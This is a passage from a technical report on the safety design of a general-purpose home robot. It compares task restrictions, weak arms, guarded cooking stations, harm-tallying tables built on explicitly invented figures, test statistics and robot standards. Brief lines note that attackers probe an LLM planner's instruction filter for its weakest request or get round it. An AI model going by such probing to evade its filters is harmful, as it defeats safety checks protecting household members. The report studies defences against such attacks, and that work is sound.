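The table illustrates how three possible scopes would apply to the home robot, and another designer could reasonably change several entries. "High force" means more force than the robot's deliberately weak arms can provide. The fixed station is the gated cooking bay described earlier, and supervision means an adult watches and can stop the robot.

| Job | What it needs | No blades or heat | Blades and heat only at the station | Everything, with supervision |
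|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up toys | None of these | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fold laundry | None of these | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wipe the counter with water | None of these | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clean the bathroom with bleach | Chemicals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Help someone put on a coat | Contact | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unload the dishwasher | Blade | All but the knives | All but the knives | Yes |
| Chop carrots with a knife | Blade | No | Yes | Yes |
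| Cook soup | Heat | No | Yes | Yes |
| Carry a hot pan to the table | Heat | No | No | Yes |
| Hand someone a knife | Blade, contact | No | No | Yes, in a sheath |
| Cut a raw squash | Blade, high force | No | No | No, too weak |
| Lift someone out of bed | High force, contact | No | No | No, too weak |

Under the strictest scope, the robot can still do five of the twelve jobs and most of a sixth. With the station, it can also chop and cook, which are probably the jobs a family most wants from a cooking robot. An adult can then carry the pan to the table, or the robot can carry it once the soup has cooled.

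The wording of a task restriction matters as much as its strictness. A ban on blades and heat still lets the robot handle bleach, which may be more dangerous than a warm pan. If the rule bans only exposed blades, the robot can still chop carrots in a closed food processor, as long as a person washes the blade.

Supervision lets the robot do the remaining jobs that its arms are strong enough for, but it is the weakest of the three protections because it relies on someone paying attention. It also saves little time if an adult has to watch the robot chop every carrot. In 1X's "Expert Mode" for NEO, people wearing VR headsets control the robot remotely for harder tasks at times the user schedules. A remote operator can use judgement that the robot lacks, but is too slow to be a good emergency stop. If the connection and the operator's reactions together take half a second, an arm moving at 0.73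 m/s travels another 37 cm.

### One robot or several machines

The alternative to restricting a general-purpose robot is to buy several single-purpose machines. A dishwasher uses very hot water and holds sharp knives, but it keeps them behind a door designed for its one job. Its maker can list its uses and test most of them. Machinery law favours this approach because it assumes that each machine has a specific application.

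Sinha and colleagues write that a general-purpose robot is appealing because the same system that cooks a meal or folds laundry might also repair a car or care for a sick relative, so nobody has to foresee each job and build a machine for it. But they also give one of the best arguments for narrow machines, that the opportunities for misuse grow with a robot's range of skills.

Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid*, doubts that general-purpose robots are as useful as their makers suggest. He had not yet seen a humanoid complete a whole chore, such as doing the laundry, from emptying the pockets to putting the clothes away. This matters for safety because a family that gets half a chore done still lives with all the hazards of the robot's body. The tidying that Huh and colleagues demonstrated in September 2026 weakens his objection but does not answer it,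 since clearing a kitchen is much simpler than doing the laundry.

Some companies are trying general-purpose robots in narrow jobs. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports on a San Francisco company that uses humanoids for a home cleaning service. Restricting the robot to cleaning leaves fewer tasks to assess, but it can still fall on someone or trap a hand.

Defenders of general robots can also argue that people who are refused help will do the dangerous job themselves. Whether refusing is safer depends on how often they do. Suppose, using invented figures, that the robot would injure someone once in 10,000 trips with a hot pan, and an adult would do so once in 4,000. If the robot refuses, and the adult carries the pan half the time and otherwise serves the soup at the stove, the injury rate is one per 8,000 requests, which is higher than if the robot had helped.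 Refusing is safer only if the adult carries the pan less than 40% of the time.

The argument for letting the robot carry hot pans is strongest for someone who lives alone and has unsteady hands, because that person would probably carry the pan anyway and is the only one it could burn. It is weaker in a house with a four-year-old, who never agreed to the risk of either the robot or a person carrying the pan. A maker could therefore sell the robot with a narrower range of tasks and let an adult unlock carrying hot pans for a particular household, provided that the arms, gripper and pan carrier are suitable.

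A home can also combine a general robot with narrow machines. The robot can load a food processor, start an induction hob or fasten a sling to a ceiling hoist, while the narrow machines supply the blade, heat and lifting force behind guards suited to each job. The robot that moves among the family can then stay weak and blunt but keep much of its versatility, because moving things between machines takes far less force than the work the machines do. The family has to buy and store more equipment, and a person still has to do the jobs that no machine covers.

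## Comparing designs when one hazard is traded for another

A weak, blunt robot that leaves cutting, heating and lifting to appliances avoids many injuries but may cause others. It may drop things that a stronger robot would hold, and people still have to do the jobs it can't. Hendershot's rule is that a design is inherently safer only with respect to a named hazard, so after each improvement the designer has to check all the other hazards again.

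### Refrigerators, solvents and air bags

Early refrigerators used chemicals such as ammonia, which is toxic and flammable, and sulphur dioxide, which is toxic and corrosive. In the 1930s manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which removed those hazards from the kitchen but turned out to damage the environment. Some home refrigerators now use isobutane, a flammable gas. This brings back a hazard that CFCs had eliminated, but the hazard is much smaller because a refrigerator can contain as little as 120 grams of the gas.

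Hendershot's second example is a factory that extracts a product with a flammable, toxic solvent. Supercritical carbon dioxide, which is hot and compressed enough to behave partly like a liquid and partly like a gas, can do the same job and doesn't burn. But the equipment then has to contain high pressure, which is a new hazard.

Early car air bags protected people in serious crashes, but they sometimes badly injured or killed small people, usually women and children, in mild collisions that would not otherwise have seriously hurt them. The first response was to tell parents to put children in the back seat, a procedural control, and to let owners disarm the bags. Disarming a bag removed that hazard but left people less protected in a serious crash. Later bags inflated with less energy, which reduced the injuries and still gave adequate protection.

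The air bag is the closest of the three parallels to a home robot, because it mainly harmed people smaller than an average adult. The contact limits for robots also come from tests on adults.

### Weak hands and slow wheels

A gripper capped at 60 N is less likely to injure a trapped finger than a stronger one, but it can barely hold the 2 kg pan by a greasy handle. Friction can support only 24 N, and lifting the pan with the acceleration assumed earlier takes 23.6 N. With a little more grease, the pan would slip and fall from counter height to the floor in about 0.4 seconds, too fast for a child to get out of the way. The ledge and hook avoid this trade between finger injuries and dropped pans.

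Slowing the robot down also has mixed effects. Carrying a pan of soup 4 m to the table takes 8 seconds at 0.5 m/s and 29 seconds at 0.14 m/s, so a child wandering the room is roughly 3.6 times as likely to run into the slower robot. The energy of a bump is proportional to the square of the robot's speed, so it falls to about a thirteenth, and the slower robot still does less harm by bumping into people. But a scald is about as bad at either speed, and its chance rises with the time the robot spends carrying the pan.

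That comparison slightly understates the slow robot's advantages, because a slow robot can stop sooner and spills less soup. A closed pan carrier makes the choice easier because, with the soup contained, the designer can set the speed mainly by how badly the robot would hurt someone it hit.

### A base that tips

The base has to be heavy enough to keep the robot from tipping over. Suppose the front wheels touch the floor 25 cm ahead of the robot's centre, and both 70 cm arms reach forwards with 2 kg in each hand. The rest of the robot has to weigh at least 15 kg to keep it upright, or 44 kg if a 16 kg child also hangs from one hand.

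The extra 29 kg only modestly lowers the speed at which the whole robot is allowed to press an adult's chest against a wall, from 0.14 to 0.11 m/s. Moving the wheels out to 35 cm instead would reduce the required 44 kg to 20 kg, but it would widen the robot from 60 to 80 cm, leaving only 10 cm on each side in a 1 m hallway. For a home with narrow hallways, the heavier base seems the better choice.

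A weak arm is safer in this case. The hanging child puts about 110 newton-metres of torque on the shoulder, but the weak motor described earlier can hold only about 28. If the gears can turn backwards, the arm sinks until the child's feet reach the floor, and the robot stays upright. If the arm were strong, or weak with its brakes locked, the child's weight would pull the robot over on top of the child.

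### An arm that swings

The evidence for flexible joints is strongest for sharp tools. *Novel Supernumerary Robotic Limb based on Variable Stiffness Actuators* (2022) describes a stabbing test with an extra robot arm for people paralysed on one side of the body. When the joints were soft before the impact, the tool did not penetrate at 0.48 m/s. Softening the joints only after the software detected the collision worked less well, because the collision lasted less than 60 milliseconds and softening took 450.

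The arm therefore has to be soft while it works, which brings back the wobble. *Design and Control of a Novel Variable Stiffness Series Elastic Actuator* (2023) explains that a softer spring lowers the frequency of the vibration. With the shoulder spring from the earlier example (500 newton-metres per radian), the home robot's outstretched arm and pan would swing about 2.2 times a second. If the motor stopped dead, the hand would overshoot by about 5 cm if it had been moving at 0.73 m/s, and by 1 cm at 0.14 m/s. A good controller can reduce both figures, but someone's fingers may be only 5 cm from the carrot on a chopping board.

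A spring can also release its energy at the wrong moment. *A New Variable Stiffness Design* (Wolf and Hirzinger, 2008) describes throwing a ball with a lacrosse stick attached to a robot joint with springs inside. The motor could turn at only 216 degrees per second, but winding up the springs first brought the stick to 588, which is 2.7 times the speed and more than seven times the kinetic energy. If the home robot's arm exceeded its motor's 0.73 m/s by the same factor, it would hit a chest at about 2 m/s, with a force of roughly 760 N instead of 280 N.

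This is close to a worst case, because Wolf and Hirzinger timed the movement to get the most speed. An arm that sticks on a drawer and breaks free would usually release less energy. The designer still can't treat the motor's top speed as the arm's. *Speed Gain in Elastic Joint Robots* (Mansfeld, Keppler and Haddadin, 2021) gives a quick way to estimate the arm's real maximum.

The benefit of elastic joints in blunt collisions may also be small. *New insights concerning intrinsic joint elasticity for safety* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2010) found that elastic joints in full-size robots did not reduce impact forces or the head-injury index compared with conventional joints, which already flex considerably. It also identified conditions in which the elastic joint could be more dangerous. Padding softens a blow without storing energy in the joints, so it is probably better to try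 first for this robot.

### When someone has fallen

A robot too weak to lift an adult can't drop one, but it also can't get someone off the floor. Lying there for hours can cause injuries, so the designer should count the inability to lift as a hazard of the weak design and not just a missing feature.

The robot can still call for help and bring a phone, water or a blanket. It could also fetch an inflatable lifting cushion, if the cushion is on wheels or light enough to carry. A cushion with an area of 0.25 square metres can raise a 70 kg person at a pressure of about 3 kilopascals, a small fraction of the pressure in a car tyre. The cushion doesn't help someone who can't sit up on it, and if a person may have broken a hip, nobody should move them until help arrives. For people who fall often and live alone, the robot's inability to get them off the floor in these cases may matter more than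 any bruise it could cause.

### Propping the gate open

Protection that keeps interrupting people's work gives them a reason to switch it off. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, from the German accident insurers (DGUV), reports a survey of 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them workplace safety professionals. On average, respondents estimated that people had defeated the safeguards on 27.2% of machines, and had done so permanently on 10%. Permanent changes also endanger anyone who doesn't know about them. Half of the respondents knew of an accident or near accident caused by a defeated safeguard.

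The usual reason was that the safeguard slowed a job down or made it impossible. Respondents most often named troubleshooting (63.3%), followed by setting up the machine (52.1%) and repairs (51.1%). In *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, Hofmann (2022) blames most tampering on protection that doesn't suit how people have to work, and reports experts' estimate that tampering alone causes around a quarter of accidents on stationary machines.

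Some kinds of protection fared much worse than others.

| Safeguard | Respondents who said people defeat it frequently or permanently |
|---|---|
| Movable guard, such as a gate that cuts the power when opened | 45.4% |
| Fixed guard, such as a fence | 32.1% |
| Protective device, such as a light barrier | 14.9% |

These figures complicate the preference for fixed barriers over sensors. A fence gets in people's way, and someone with a spanner can take it down. DGUV says light barriers scored better because they hinder people less. The home robot's cooking station relies on a gate, the type of guard that people defeat most often.

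These are all estimates by people who chose to answer a survey, and they may be wrong by a lot, but they suggest that better design and rules can help. In 2006 DGUV's predecessor reported an expert estimate that tampering affected at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, and 57.3% of the later respondents thought the problem had declined over the previous ten years. Tampering was also more common where managers tolerated it, affecting 33% of machines compared with 22.9% elsewhere. In a home, the person responsible for safety is often also the person trying to get the task done.

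People may like a cautious robot and still want to override it. In *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (2024), 15 participants preferred a robot that adapted its behaviour to them, and several said the non-adaptive one had frightened or stressed them. But three of the 15 said they would probably choose the non-adaptive robot if they had high performance targets.

A maker can look for these incentives before selling the robot. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a checklist that marks each incentive to bypass a safeguard as slight or significant, so a company can deal with the significant ones first. One of its remedies is a special operating mode for the job that the safeguard obstructs. At the cooking station, the arms could switch to a slow, weak mode when an adult opens the gate to taste the soup, as long as the robot has put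 down its knife first.

### Feeling safe

People may also take more risks around a machine because they believe it is safe. Researchers writing in Medical Xpress (2023) had workers do roofing jobs on a virtual roof with three levels of fall protection. With guardrails and a fall-arrest system, the workers stepped closer to the edge, leaned over it and spent longer exposed to a fall. Their risk-taking rose by as much as 55%.

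Guardrails can still reduce injuries overall. If people expose themselves to a danger 55% more, protection only has to prevent more than about 35% of injuries at each exposure (1 − 1/1.55). The workers also knew that they couldn't fall off a virtual roof.

Other research suggests that the extra risk-taking usually cancels only part of the benefit, if it happens at all. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that people came closer to someone in a mask, but that this offset at most part of the protection. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* cites a pooled analysis in which helmets reduced cyclists' injuries, with limited evidence of any negative effect, and reports that studies of other safety measures had mixed results. *Is it worth the risk* (Bier, Hafner and colleagues, 2022) reports that workplace studies are rare and mostly weak, so nobody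 knows much about the long-term effect there.

People seem to come to trust robots quickly. *Filtering Touch*, a study of factory workers, quotes an operator who soon stopped thinking about dangerous contact with a collaborative robot. The operator contrasted the robot with ordinary machines, which would keep closing on a trapped hand. *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration*, a review, reports that people who trust collaborative robots more supervise them less.

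This trust is reasonable when the arm is too weak to hurt anyone. But in a home, the same arm sometimes carries a hot pan, and a child who has learned that the arm is harmless may grab it then. Even a very gentle robot therefore needs to keep its pan covered.

### Jobs that pass to a person

Knives and ladders raise the same problem as the hot pan, because if the robot may not use them, someone in the family will. A rule against ladders improves the robot's accident record, but it makes nobody safer if an unsteady 80-year-old climbs up to change the light bulb instead. NEO's owners likewise have to handle hot, sharp and heavy things themselves.

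The right comparison is between the total harm to everyone with the robot and without it. For each job, the designer adds the harm from the times the robot does it to the harm from the times a person does it. The total must also include harm the robot causes just by being in the way, and account for any change in how often the job is done. For example, a family that cooks more because chopping has become easy will also handle more hot pans.

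Hendershot describes a chemical company that faced a similar choice. A waste pipe burst one weekend in an empty building because water had helped the waste decompose. The company then kept water out of its vessels wherever it could, which meant disposing of watery waste it had previously recycled. The investigators compared the two hazards and decided that a small stream of extra waste was better than the risk of another burst.

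The total number of injuries still doesn't show who gets hurt. A design that keeps an adult cook from cutting a finger but lets the robot's arm hit a four-year-old may be worse, even if the total stays the same.

### Three robots and a household without one

To compare designs, the maker can list the hazards in rows and the designs in columns, including one column for having no robot. Each cell combines how often people meet the hazard, how likely each encounter is to injure them, and how severe the injury would be. The figures below are invented to show the method, and a real maker would have to measure its own.

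Suppose 1,000 households each chop vegetables 300 times a year and carry a hot pan 300 times a year. A bruise or small cut counts as 1 point, and an injury that needs a doctor counts as 10. The three robots work as follows.

- The first has strong arms and an instruction filter. It uses an ordinary knife and carries open pans among the family.
- The second has weak arms. It chops with a closed food processor and carries pans in a closed carrier.
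- The third has strong arms and uses knives and heat only at a station behind a gate. An adult carries the pan to the table, and the robot tidies the rest of the house.

People get a minor cut once in 1,000 chopping sessions. The strong robot with a filter injures someone badly enough to need a doctor once in 30,000 sessions, and the robot behind the gate does so once in 300,000. The food processor injures nobody, but people still do a tenth of the chopping by hand. Burns from pans all need a doctor. They happen at the rates assumed earlier, once in 4,000 trips for a person and once in 10,000 for the robot, and the closed carrier halves the robot's rate.

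Across the 1,000 households, the robots' arms hit or trap someone 50 times a year, or 25 times if the robots do half their work behind a gate. A strong arm causes an injury that needs a doctor. A weak one leaves a bruise, but the weak gripper drops twice as many things.

| Harm in points per year | No robot | Strong arms, filter | Weak arms, appliances | Strong arms, station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
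| Knife cuts | 300 | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| Burns from pans | 750 | 300 | 150 | 750 |
| Blows and trapped hands | 0 | 500 | 50 | 250 |
| Things the robot drops | 0 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Total | 1,050 | 920 | 270 | 1,030 |
| Jobs left to people | All | None of these | A tenth of the chopping | Carrying pans |

The maker should go through the rows before looking at the total, because the total doesn't show which hazards are new or who they could harm. The robot with strong arms and a filter results in slightly less harm overall than no robot, but only because it prevents so many burns and cuts. It also adds 500 points from a hazard the household never had before, and much of that could fall on the child.

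The station does not reduce burns, because an adult still carries every pan. Letting the robot take the pan to the table in the closed carrier would cut the burns row to 150 and the total to 430. The weak robot drops more things, which the family can partly solve by using plastic cups.

The weak robot comes out best on these figures, but several assumptions matter.

If the food processor is such a nuisance to set up and wash that people do more than about 63% of the chopping with a knife, the station with the closed carrier becomes safer than the weak robot. But if the family props the station's gate open a quarter of the time, the station's total rises from 430 to about 515.

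The comparison with having no robot depends on how injuries are weighted. If an injury that needs a doctor counts as 100 points instead of 10, the strong robot with a filter is no longer better than having no robot, because it scores 9,020 and the household without a robot scores 7,800. The weak robot still comes first, at 1,620.

The case for a filter depends mostly on how often the arm hits people. Even if a better filter prevented every knife and pan injury, the strong robot would score 520 with the original weights, almost twice the weak robot's score. It would score lower only if the arms hit or trapped people fewer than about 22 times a year in the 1,000 households, instead of 50. That rate might be realistic for careful adults living alone, but it is much less plausible for families with small children.

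Even 50 harmful contacts a year may be optimistic. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right still makes 100 mistakes a day. At that rate, 1,000 robots would make 3.65 billion movements a year, so 50 harmful contacts would mean only one in every 73 million movements. Most mistakes happen when nobody is within reach, which makes harmful contacts much rarer than mistakes, but a maker who relies on a filter to justify selling strong arms would need evidence that they are this rare.

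## Testing the design and meeting the standards

Each kind of safety claim needs its own test. Measuring how hard a weak motor can push takes about a day, but it takes a huge number of trials to show that a filter keeps harmful contacts extremely rare. Some tests also show much more than others about safety in jobs nobody has tried.

### Driving the arm into a spring

To check that a robot stays within a force limit, a tester drives its arm into an instrument that simulates a body part. A typical instrument has a soft pad, a spring about as stiff as the body part, and a sensor that records the force. Pressure-sensitive film on the pad shows whether a corner or knuckle of the robot concentrated the force on a small area. The tester notes the peak force in the first half second and the force that remains afterwards, because brief impacts and clamping have different limits.

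An instrument bolted to a table can't recoil, so it represents a hand held against the counter. When the home robot moves toward such a hand at the robot's limit of 0.19 m/s, the contact formula predicts a force of 138 N, just below the limit of 140 N. But one of the commercial arms that Kirschner and colleagues measured hit about 50% harder than the formula predicted. The same error here would raise the force to about 210 N. The tester therefore has to try the arm in many positions, such as close to the body and at full stretch. Twelve positions, three body parts and four repeats make 144 tests, which one person can finish in a day.

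To measure stopping distance, the tester stops the robot many times from full speed, with its heaviest load and its arms outstretched, and uses the longest result instead of the average. The earlier example used a stopping time of 0.3 s. If an occasional stop takes 0.4 s, an adult walking at 1.6 m/s gets 16 cm closer, so the protective distance has to grow by at least that much. The test should also include wet tiles, a loose rug and worn brakes.

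According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires a normal stop as well as an emergency stop. The normal stop must not release the load by accident, and having one should keep people from using the emergency stop for everyday purposes. A tester of the home robot should try both stops while it carries a full pan of soup.

### How often a sensor fails

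A sensor that stops a robot's arm can break without anyone noticing until a child walks up. Engineers rate the reliability of such a safety function with a performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). The level depends mainly on how often dangerous failures occur, meaning failures that leave the function unable to work when someone needs it. Level b requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours of operation, level c fewer than about one per 330,000 hours, and level d fewer than one per million hours.

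Engineers calculate the rate of dangerous failures from the reliability of the parts, whether a second circuit can take over, and how many faults the system detects by itself. Suppose 1,000 home robots each work two hours a day, or 730,000 hours a year altogether. They would have fewer than one dangerous failure a year between them at performance level d, but could have seven at level b.

The older industrial standards required level d for nearly every safety function. IBF Solutions explains that in the 2025 edition, the default level depends on the function. The default is c for an emergency stop, and d for a stop triggered by a protective device and for limiting the robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 mm/s. A designer can choose another level after a more thorough risk assessment.

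The new edition also adds a class for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, and usually requires only level b for their controls. This seems sensible, because a failed sensor matters less when the arm can't hurt anyone.

A good performance level doesn't show that a camera can recognise a child. The software can mistake a toddler under a blanket for laundry even when every part is working perfectly. The maker has to test for that kind of error, as with an instruction filter.

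### What thirteen clean trials can show

With their filter, four of the models that Zhu and colleagues tested did no harm in 13 runs each on a physical arm. Suppose a robot's true harm rate is p and the runs are independent. The chance that all 13 go well is (1 − p)^13. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.206.

A robot that does harm in about 21% of its runs has a 5% chance of completing 13 trials without doing any. At 95% confidence, 13 harmless trials therefore rule out only harm rates above about 21%.

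When many trials produce no harm, the upper limit on the rate of harm is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. GPT-6 Astra's 276 harmless runs in simulation give a limit of 1.1%. But those runs covered 92 tasks three times each, and repeats of the same task are likely to turn out alike. Counting each task once raises the limit to 3.2%.

The next table shows how many harmless trials in a row a maker needs to support a claimed rate at 95% confidence. The times assume 249 seconds per trial, the average in simulation for Zhu and colleagues' two strongest OpenAI planners with the filter.

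| Claim: harm in fewer than | Harmless trials needed | Time on one simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 5 | 14 | 1 hour |
| 1 run in 100 | 299 | 21 hours |
| 1 run in 10,000 | 29,956 | 86 days |
| 1 run in 1 million | About 3 million | 24 years |

Simulators can run in parallel, so cost isn't the main obstacle. Zhu and colleagues put the total cost of a run at about $0.79, so the 30,000 trials in the third row would cost about $24,000. People judged the outcomes in that study, and doing the same here would add 500 hours of work at a minute per run. A robot whose true failure rate was exactly 1 in 10,000 would fail the test 95% of the time. The maker therefore needs either a robot much safer than claimed or a larger test that allows for a few failures.

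Choosing the trials is the harder problem. The calculation applies only to tasks like those in the test, in similar proportions, and nobody can list everything a family will ask for. Thirty thousand runs of moving cups past laptops reveal little about how the robot would act with a child hiding in the laundry basket. Attackers add to the problem because they look for the request the filter handles worst and then repeat it.

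Use in homes would be a more realistic test. The earlier comparison assumed that the robot burns someone once in 10,000 trips with a hot pan. If robots in a hundred households each carried 300 hot pans a year, they would make 30,000 trips in a year, enough to test that assumption, but the families would bear the risk. Trials before sale are still worthwhile because they expose faults that the maker can fix and show which of two filters is better.

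### What one measurement of a weak motor can show

The greatest force a motor can produce doesn't depend on what the robot is asked to do, so a tester can measure it by blocking the arm, applying full power and reading the force. If the home robot has the balancing spring described earlier and a shoulder motor that can produce at most 28 newton-metres, its arm should press with about 80 N at a point 35 cm from the shoulder. It can't push harder there, even in a job its maker never imagined or for an attacker who has got round the filter. A cold motor on a full battery may be slightly stronger, so the tester should measure under those conditions, on several robots from the production line.

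Because of leverage, the same motor presses with 140 N at 20 cm from the shoulder and 280 N at 10 cm. A hand caught closer than 20 cm would be pressed with more than the 140 N clamping limit, so the designer has to cover that part of the arm or leave enough room for a hand.

A force measurement also leaves out whatever the robot is holding. A force of 80 N is acceptable for a blunt arm, but it is slightly more than the 76.5 N needed on average to push a knife through bare skin. The measurement doesn't cover the risk from hot soup or from the robot toppling over, either.

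Wear can make a test result out of date. Foam hardens, springs weaken, and a clutch meant to slip can stick. The tester should put one robot through several years' worth of movements and measure it again. Owners can also change the robot by fitting a stronger motor or removing greasy padding. Unusual fasteners and parts that fit only one way discourage this, but they can't prevent it.

These gaps are easier to deal with than those in a filter's trials. The maker can name each one and check it separately, but can't list every request the filter wasn't tested on.

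### The robot standards in late 2026

Standards give makers and reviewers agreed tests and limits, but the most detailed robot standard doesn't cover home use. The table lists the latest status of the main texts.

| Standard | Subject | Status | Does it fit the home robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2 | Industrial robots and their workplaces | Published in 2025 | No |
| ISO 13482, first edition | Personal care robots | Published in 2014 | Yes |
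| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots in homes and businesses | Final draft | Yes, once published |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance | Committee draft | No |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Working draft | Probably not |
| ISO 18646-5 | Performance tests for legged service robots | Published in July 2026 | No |

The second part of ISO 10218 absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, the specification behind the contact limits used earlier, including three ways for people and robots to work together: a person can guide the arm by hand, the robot can keep a protective distance, or the maker can limit the robot's power and force so that contact doesn't injure the person. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of the standard, which covers the robot itself, excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, so a home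 robot's maker can use its methods but can't claim to comply with it.

The standard for the home robot is ISO 13482. ISO's listing for the new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, describes a final draft that is awaiting approval and includes requirements for physical contact between people and robots. Intertek, a testing company, already uses the name "EN ISO 13482:2026" in its webinar *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, but that doesn't establish that ISO has published the new edition. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), contains no requirements for transporting people, so the maker of a robot that carries someone from a bed to a wheelchair would need to find them in another source.

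No published safety standard is written specifically for robots that fall over without power. The one ISO is developing, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers such machines only in workplaces closed to the public, and refers makers of household robots to standards such as ISO 13482. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests completion in mid-2028.

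In September 2026, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarized a guide to five ISO texts meant to cover humanoid and legged robots, none of which had been published according to the guide. ISO's listings support this for the two main safety texts, but one of the others appears to have been published. The five apparently included a text on legged locomotion, and the German standards body sells ISO's standard on that subject, *Robotics* (2026), in an edition dated July 2026. That standard covers tests of how well a robot walks, so it doesn't fill the gap in safety requirements.

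Sárosi's review of humanoid safety found that researchers have been slow to adapt key safety standards to advances in the technology.

### Europe's Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, legally requires makers to follow ISO 12100's order of measures. They must first reduce risks as far as possible through inherently safe design, then use guards and protective devices, and then tell users about the risks that remain.

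Unlike ISO 12100, the Regulation protects domestic animals "where appropriate", so it may cover the dog under the table. If ordinary people might use the machine, the maker must supply the essential safety information on paper. The maker must also keep the technical documentation for at least ten years and show authorities the relevant source code if they need it to check compliance.

Makers of machines that learn have further duties. The risk assessment must cover how the maker intends the machine's behaviour to evolve. Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the maker must keep that data for a year. A log must also show which versions of the safety software were installed over the previous five years. It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

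Makers of most machines may assess their own products. The European Parliament's summary *Regulation on machinery products* lists six higher-risk categories that need an outside assessment. Four are conventional, such as vehicle lifts. The other two cover safety functions that rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour", one for components sold separately and one for systems built into a machine.

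A robot may fall into these categories if a neural network has to stop its arm before it hits a child, but not if the network only plans how to pick up toys. The first case is uncertain because the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour" in technical terms, and AI practitioners and lawyers disagree about it (Cristal Standards, 2025). A maker could argue that a network no longer evolves if it stops learning before the robot is sold. Makers have much less need to settle the question if their robot is safe because its motor is weak.

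The European Commission can also add to the list a category of machine that presents a serious inherent risk if, for example, it lacks suitable standards or the methods for assessing its risks are uncertain. General-purpose home robots could plausibly meet both conditions.

The Regulation may not apply to some home robots at all, because it excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the Union's laws on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner might count as such an appliance, in which case its maker would follow those laws instead. The exclusion is much less suited to a robot that handles knives, so a maker should settle with the authorities whether it applies before choosing a test plan.

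The standards that support the Regulation are also in transition. When the Commission lists a standard as harmonised, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements it covers. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts of ISO 10218 to the list under the old Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026, but it also repeals that list from 20 January 2027. After that, a standard carries this presumption only if the Commission lists it under the new Regulation. Le Fil Robotique notes that the delays to parts of the EU's AI Act don't postpone the January date.

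### The United States and China

American industry has adopted ISO 10218 as a national standard (Control Design, *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*), and the current edition is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 (Mattalian, *Q&A*, 2026). A separate series covers mobile industrial robots. Its third and final part covers the duties of the companies that use them (Automation World, *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series*, 2026).

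OSHA, the federal workplace regulator, has no rule written for robots. According to AIplusInfo's *Introduction to robot safety standards*, OSHA relies on its machine-guarding rule and on employers' general duty to keep workplaces safe. These workplace requirements don't protect a family at home. The closest North American standard for a home robot is UL 3300, which covers service robots and which Intertek pairs with ISO 13482.

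China is moving towards compulsory rules. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports a draft plan, published in August, to write at least 100 key standards by 2028. The industry ministry went further in *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (MIIT, 2026), which invites public comments from 3 to 9 December on plans for nine mandatory national standards.

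The nine standards include electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design for humanoids, according to 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*. The ethics standard would require a robot to keep reminding people that it is a robot, and to get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact. The mechanical standard is more relevant to trapped hands, but so far there is only a proposal to write it. The standards may not cover a wheeled robot with two arms, depending on how they define "humanoid".

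### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer of a finished design can ask for six entries per hazard. The examples below concern the home robot's arm pressing someone's hand against the counter. The force reading is invented.

| Check | Entry to accept | Entry to send back |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard named | "The upper arm or forearm presses a hand against the counter" | "Collision risk" |
| Higher control tried | "Weaker shoulder motor and a balancing spring, both adopted" | "The filter rejects dangerous requests" |
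| Reason recorded | "Holding a 2 kg pan at full stretch takes 14 newton-metres, and the motor has twice that as a reserve" | "Customers expect a strong robot" |
| Limit measured | "Highest of 50 readings 35 cm from the shoulder: 88 N, with a cold motor and full battery" | "About 80 N by calculation" |
| Residual risk stated | "Within about 20 cm of the shoulder the force can exceed 140 N. A cover keeps hands out unless someone removes it" | "None" |
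| Re-assessment after each update | "Repeat the filter trials for every new model, and the force test after any change to the motor, gears, spring or battery" | "Annual review" |

The last entry should go beyond what European law requires. Under the Machinery Regulation, an unforeseen change that increases risk triggers a duty to re-assess only if it also requires new protective devices that alter the safety control system, or extra measures to ensure stability or strength. An update that makes the robot more likely to carry an open pan past a child could increase the risk without triggering that duty.

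After an update to the planning software, the maker has to repeat the filter's trials, because the old results came from a different model. The force measurement should still be valid, since the motor and gears are the same. If an update can change the measured force, the reviewer should class the force limit as an active control.
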